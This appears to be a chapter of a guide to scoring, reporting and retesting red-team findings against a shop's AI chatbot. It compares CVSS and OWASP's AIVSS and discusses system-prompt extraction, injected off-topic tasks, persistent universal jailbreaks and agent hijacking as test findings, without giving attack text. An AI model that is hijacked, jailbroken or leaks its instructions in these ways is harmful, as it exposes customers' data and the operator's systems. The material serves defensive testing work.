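CVSS works reasonably well for the order-lookup tool, where one customer can read another's data. It works less well for the chatbot's answers. These are approximate base scores under version 4.0, assuming an attacker needs only a customer account:

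| Finding | Base score | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup returns other customers' orders | 7.1 | Serious loss of confidentiality |
| Customers can read the system prompt | 5.3 | Limited loss of confidentiality, if the assessor considers the prompt restricted |
| Chatbot gives an off-topic answer | 0 | No loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| Chatbot gives dangerous advice about a heater | 0 | The same |

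The heater advice could cause a fire, yet it scores lower than leaking a harmless system prompt. Another assessor might treat the bad advice as a limited loss of integrity and score it 5.3. CVSS 4.0 can record danger to people, but not in the base score.

CVSS also doesn't record how often an attack succeeds. It rates attack complexity only as low or high, which can't distinguish an answer that appears once in 50 attempts from one that appears 40 times. It doesn't count the people affected either, so a fault that exposes 200,000 customers can get the same score as one that exposes 20 million.

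*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) rates 56 attacks on language models using CVSS and three other systems. Scores varied little between attacks, though systems with more general factors distinguished them better.

The study's method may have exaggerated the similarity. Three language models scored the attacks, and the researchers averaged the results, which can hide disagreement. People then checked the reasoning. The study also scored attacks in general rather than against particular products, although a jailbreak matters much more in some products than in others. The study gives the shop a reason to be cautious about CVSS for model faults, but it doesn't show that experts would give every finding in a real product the same score.

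*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) is one of two newer methods that extend CVSS to AI systems. It scores a complete attack path through several faults and counts damage only at the attacker's final goal. This suits combined attacks like CAISI's, in which each fault looked harmless on its own. When no published software fault closely matches an LLM threat, the method uses the values of a similar one, so the score still depends on the assessor's judgement.

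The other method is AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents from OWASP. Version 0.8 calculates a score as follows:

- AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

C is the CVSS 4.0 base score. F is the sum of ten factors, such as the agent's autonomy and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T ranges from 0.5 to 1, depending on whether attackers already use the fault. M ranges from 0.67 with strong protections to 1 with weak ones.

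Suppose the shop's assessor gives the chatbot F = 3 and uses the default values T = 0.97 and M = 1. The order-lookup score rises from 7.1 to 7.9 and the system-prompt score from 5.3 to 6.7. The method adds more to lower scores because they are further from the maximum. If F, T and M are the same for every finding, the findings stay in the same order, so AIVSS would be more useful to a company comparing several agents than to a shop with one chatbot.

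OWASP's advice on using the scores is useful in any system. OWASP tells assessors not to average scores and to treat those in the same severity band as equivalent, so 9.4 and 9.7 should have equal priority. When a high score comes mostly from the agent's abilities, OWASP recommends restricting those abilities, because fixing the underlying software fault would not reduce the risk much.

### Rating three findings from the shop

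The testers rate three findings as they stood before any repairs. In the first, the chatbot recommended a film in one of 50 attempts when a customer asked for a recommendation. In the second, the app's order-status screen calls the order-lookup tool directly, and any customer can change the order number in that request to read the order of any of the shop's 200,000 customers. The third is that the system prompt is readable.

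| Factor | Off-topic answer | Order lookup | Readable system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Customer account | Customer account | Customer account |
| Skill | None | Basic knowledge of web requests | Almost none |
| Repeatability | 1 in 50 | Every time | Most attempts |
| People affected | The customer who asked | Up to 200,000 | None directly |
| Reversibility | Nothing to undo | The shop can't take back an address | Nothing to undo |
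| Detectability | Visible in the chat record | Each request looks normal | Visible in the chat record |
| **Rating** | **Low** | **Critical** | **For information** |

The off-topic answer costs the shop a fraction of a penny and harms nobody. One result in 50 also gives only a rough estimate of how often it happens, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 11%. The testers should report "1 in 50" rather than "2%" so that readers can see how little evidence there is.

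Microsoft (2023) considered it a vulnerability when someone injected an instruction that made a model perform a completely different task, but not when someone injected irrelevant information. A customer who used the shop's chatbot as a free programming assistant would have found a vulnerability by this definition, but a minor one for the shop unless the bill became large. An answer on the wrong topic could also be serious if it contained medical advice or made a legally binding offer on the shop's behalf.

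**The order lookup flaw** is critical, although CVSS rates it only as high. The attack works every time and can expose every customer, some of whom may be hiding from a violent former partner. The shop should switch off the app's direct connection the same day, even if customers temporarily lose the order-status screen. The shop must also add the ownership check before it considers the flaw fixed, because the chatbot can still call the tool.

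The readable system prompt doesn't need an urgent fix. The shop should assume that customers will read the prompt, and should keep secrets out of it. The rating would change if a developer later added a supplier's password or a staff discount code, so the shop should check for secrets whenever someone edits the prompt.

### What to include for each finding

Someone who didn't attend the test should be able to understand a finding, repeat it and know who will repair it. The entry for the order lookup might contain this:

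| Part | What the testers write |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Test account A read test account B's order in 20 of 20 attempts; the requests, times and app version are attached |
| Affected routes | Direct requests with any customer login; also the chatbot, less reliably |
| Failed control | The order-lookup tool doesn't check who owns the order |
| Rating | Critical, with a reason for each of the six factors |
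| Owner | The named developer responsible for the tool |
| Repair | Switch off the direct connection today, then check ownership on the server |
| Retest | Repeat on every affected route after the repair and after each release |

The failed control is the easiest part of a finding to get wrong. If testers write "the chatbot reveals addresses", a developer may change the system prompt and leave the real fault in place. Writing "the tool doesn't check who owns the order" leads the developer to the correct repair.

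OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting how to reproduce a finding and how often it occurred. For a model fault, the testers should also record the model version, the system prompt, the exact wording they used and the number of attempts. They should give the technical staff any attack text separately, because managers don't need it and the main report may reach many people.

Sinha and colleagues expect a red team to demonstrate a fault, argue fairly for the risk it poses, and work with the host organisation on a repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a stricter division at Microsoft, where the red team only identifies risks and the product teams develop the solutions. The shop's testers should suggest repairs, but a developer who knows the order database may find a better one.

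### Retesting server and model faults

The shop can often repair a server fault completely. After the developers add the ownership check, every request for someone else's order should return "not found". The testers then repeat the original request, try to read and change another customer's order, and check every affected route. If all the tests pass, they can close the finding. The shop should run the same tests automatically after each release in case a later change removes the check.

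Companies can sometimes make such repairs quickly. OpenAI fixed the weakness behind CAISI's attack in one day. A later flaw, AgentForger, let an attacker email tasks to a hidden agent. The security company Zenity disclosed it on 4 June and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June, according to SecurityWeek.

Improving a model or filter usually takes longer and rarely removes the fault completely. OpenAI and AISI spent from May to August 2025 strengthening the safeguards against biological misuse. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to ordinary engineering repairs, and others to OpenAI retraining parts of its filters. AISI believed the safeguards became substantially stronger, but near the end it could still find universal jailbreaks, although doing so took much more effort.

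Other tests suggest this is normal. NIST describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model.

A model fault therefore needs a target failure rate instead of a "fixed" or "not fixed" label. For the off-topic answer, the shop might accept one failure in 100 attempts. For a more serious fault, it should require a lower rate and limit the damage in other ways. A named manager should accept the remaining risk and set a date for the next measurement.

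The retest has to be large enough to detect an improvement. By the 3/n rule, the testers would need about 150 attempts without a failure to show that the rate had fallen below 2%, and about 300 for the 1% target.

The testers should also use new attacks, because a developer may have trained the model to resist only the old ones. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. When CAISI designed new attacks for the upgraded model, they succeeded far more often. That model is now old, but the same could happen with a new model from the shop's AI company. The shop's report should show the results for old and new attacks separately, since a combined rate could hide a new weakness.

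### Stating what was not tested

A reader may take silence about part of the product as a sign that it is safe. OWASP AI Exchange therefore treats untested areas as findings and asks testers to list them. The shop's report might include this table:

| Area not tested | Reason | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company's servers | No permission | Whether an attacker could change the model there |
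| Messages in languages other than English | Not enough time | Whether the filters work in those languages |
| The parcel company's own filter | The company didn't reply | Whether anything screens its customers' messages |
| The chatbot during heavy use | Risk of disrupting real customers | Whether a safeguard fails when the server is busy |

Each reason suggests a different next step. The shop can ask the AI company for its own test results, pay for two more days to test other languages, and test heavy use on the staging copy. If the parcel company still doesn't reply, the shop can put its own filter on that route.

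Each entry should also name who will decide what to do and by when. Otherwise the same gaps may appear in next year's report. The testers should describe partial tests too. For example, "Spanish: 20 ordinary questions, no attacks" is much more useful than a tick beside "languages".

The report should state when testing ended and which versions of the model, system prompt, filters and app the testers used, because a later change to any of them can make some results out of date.
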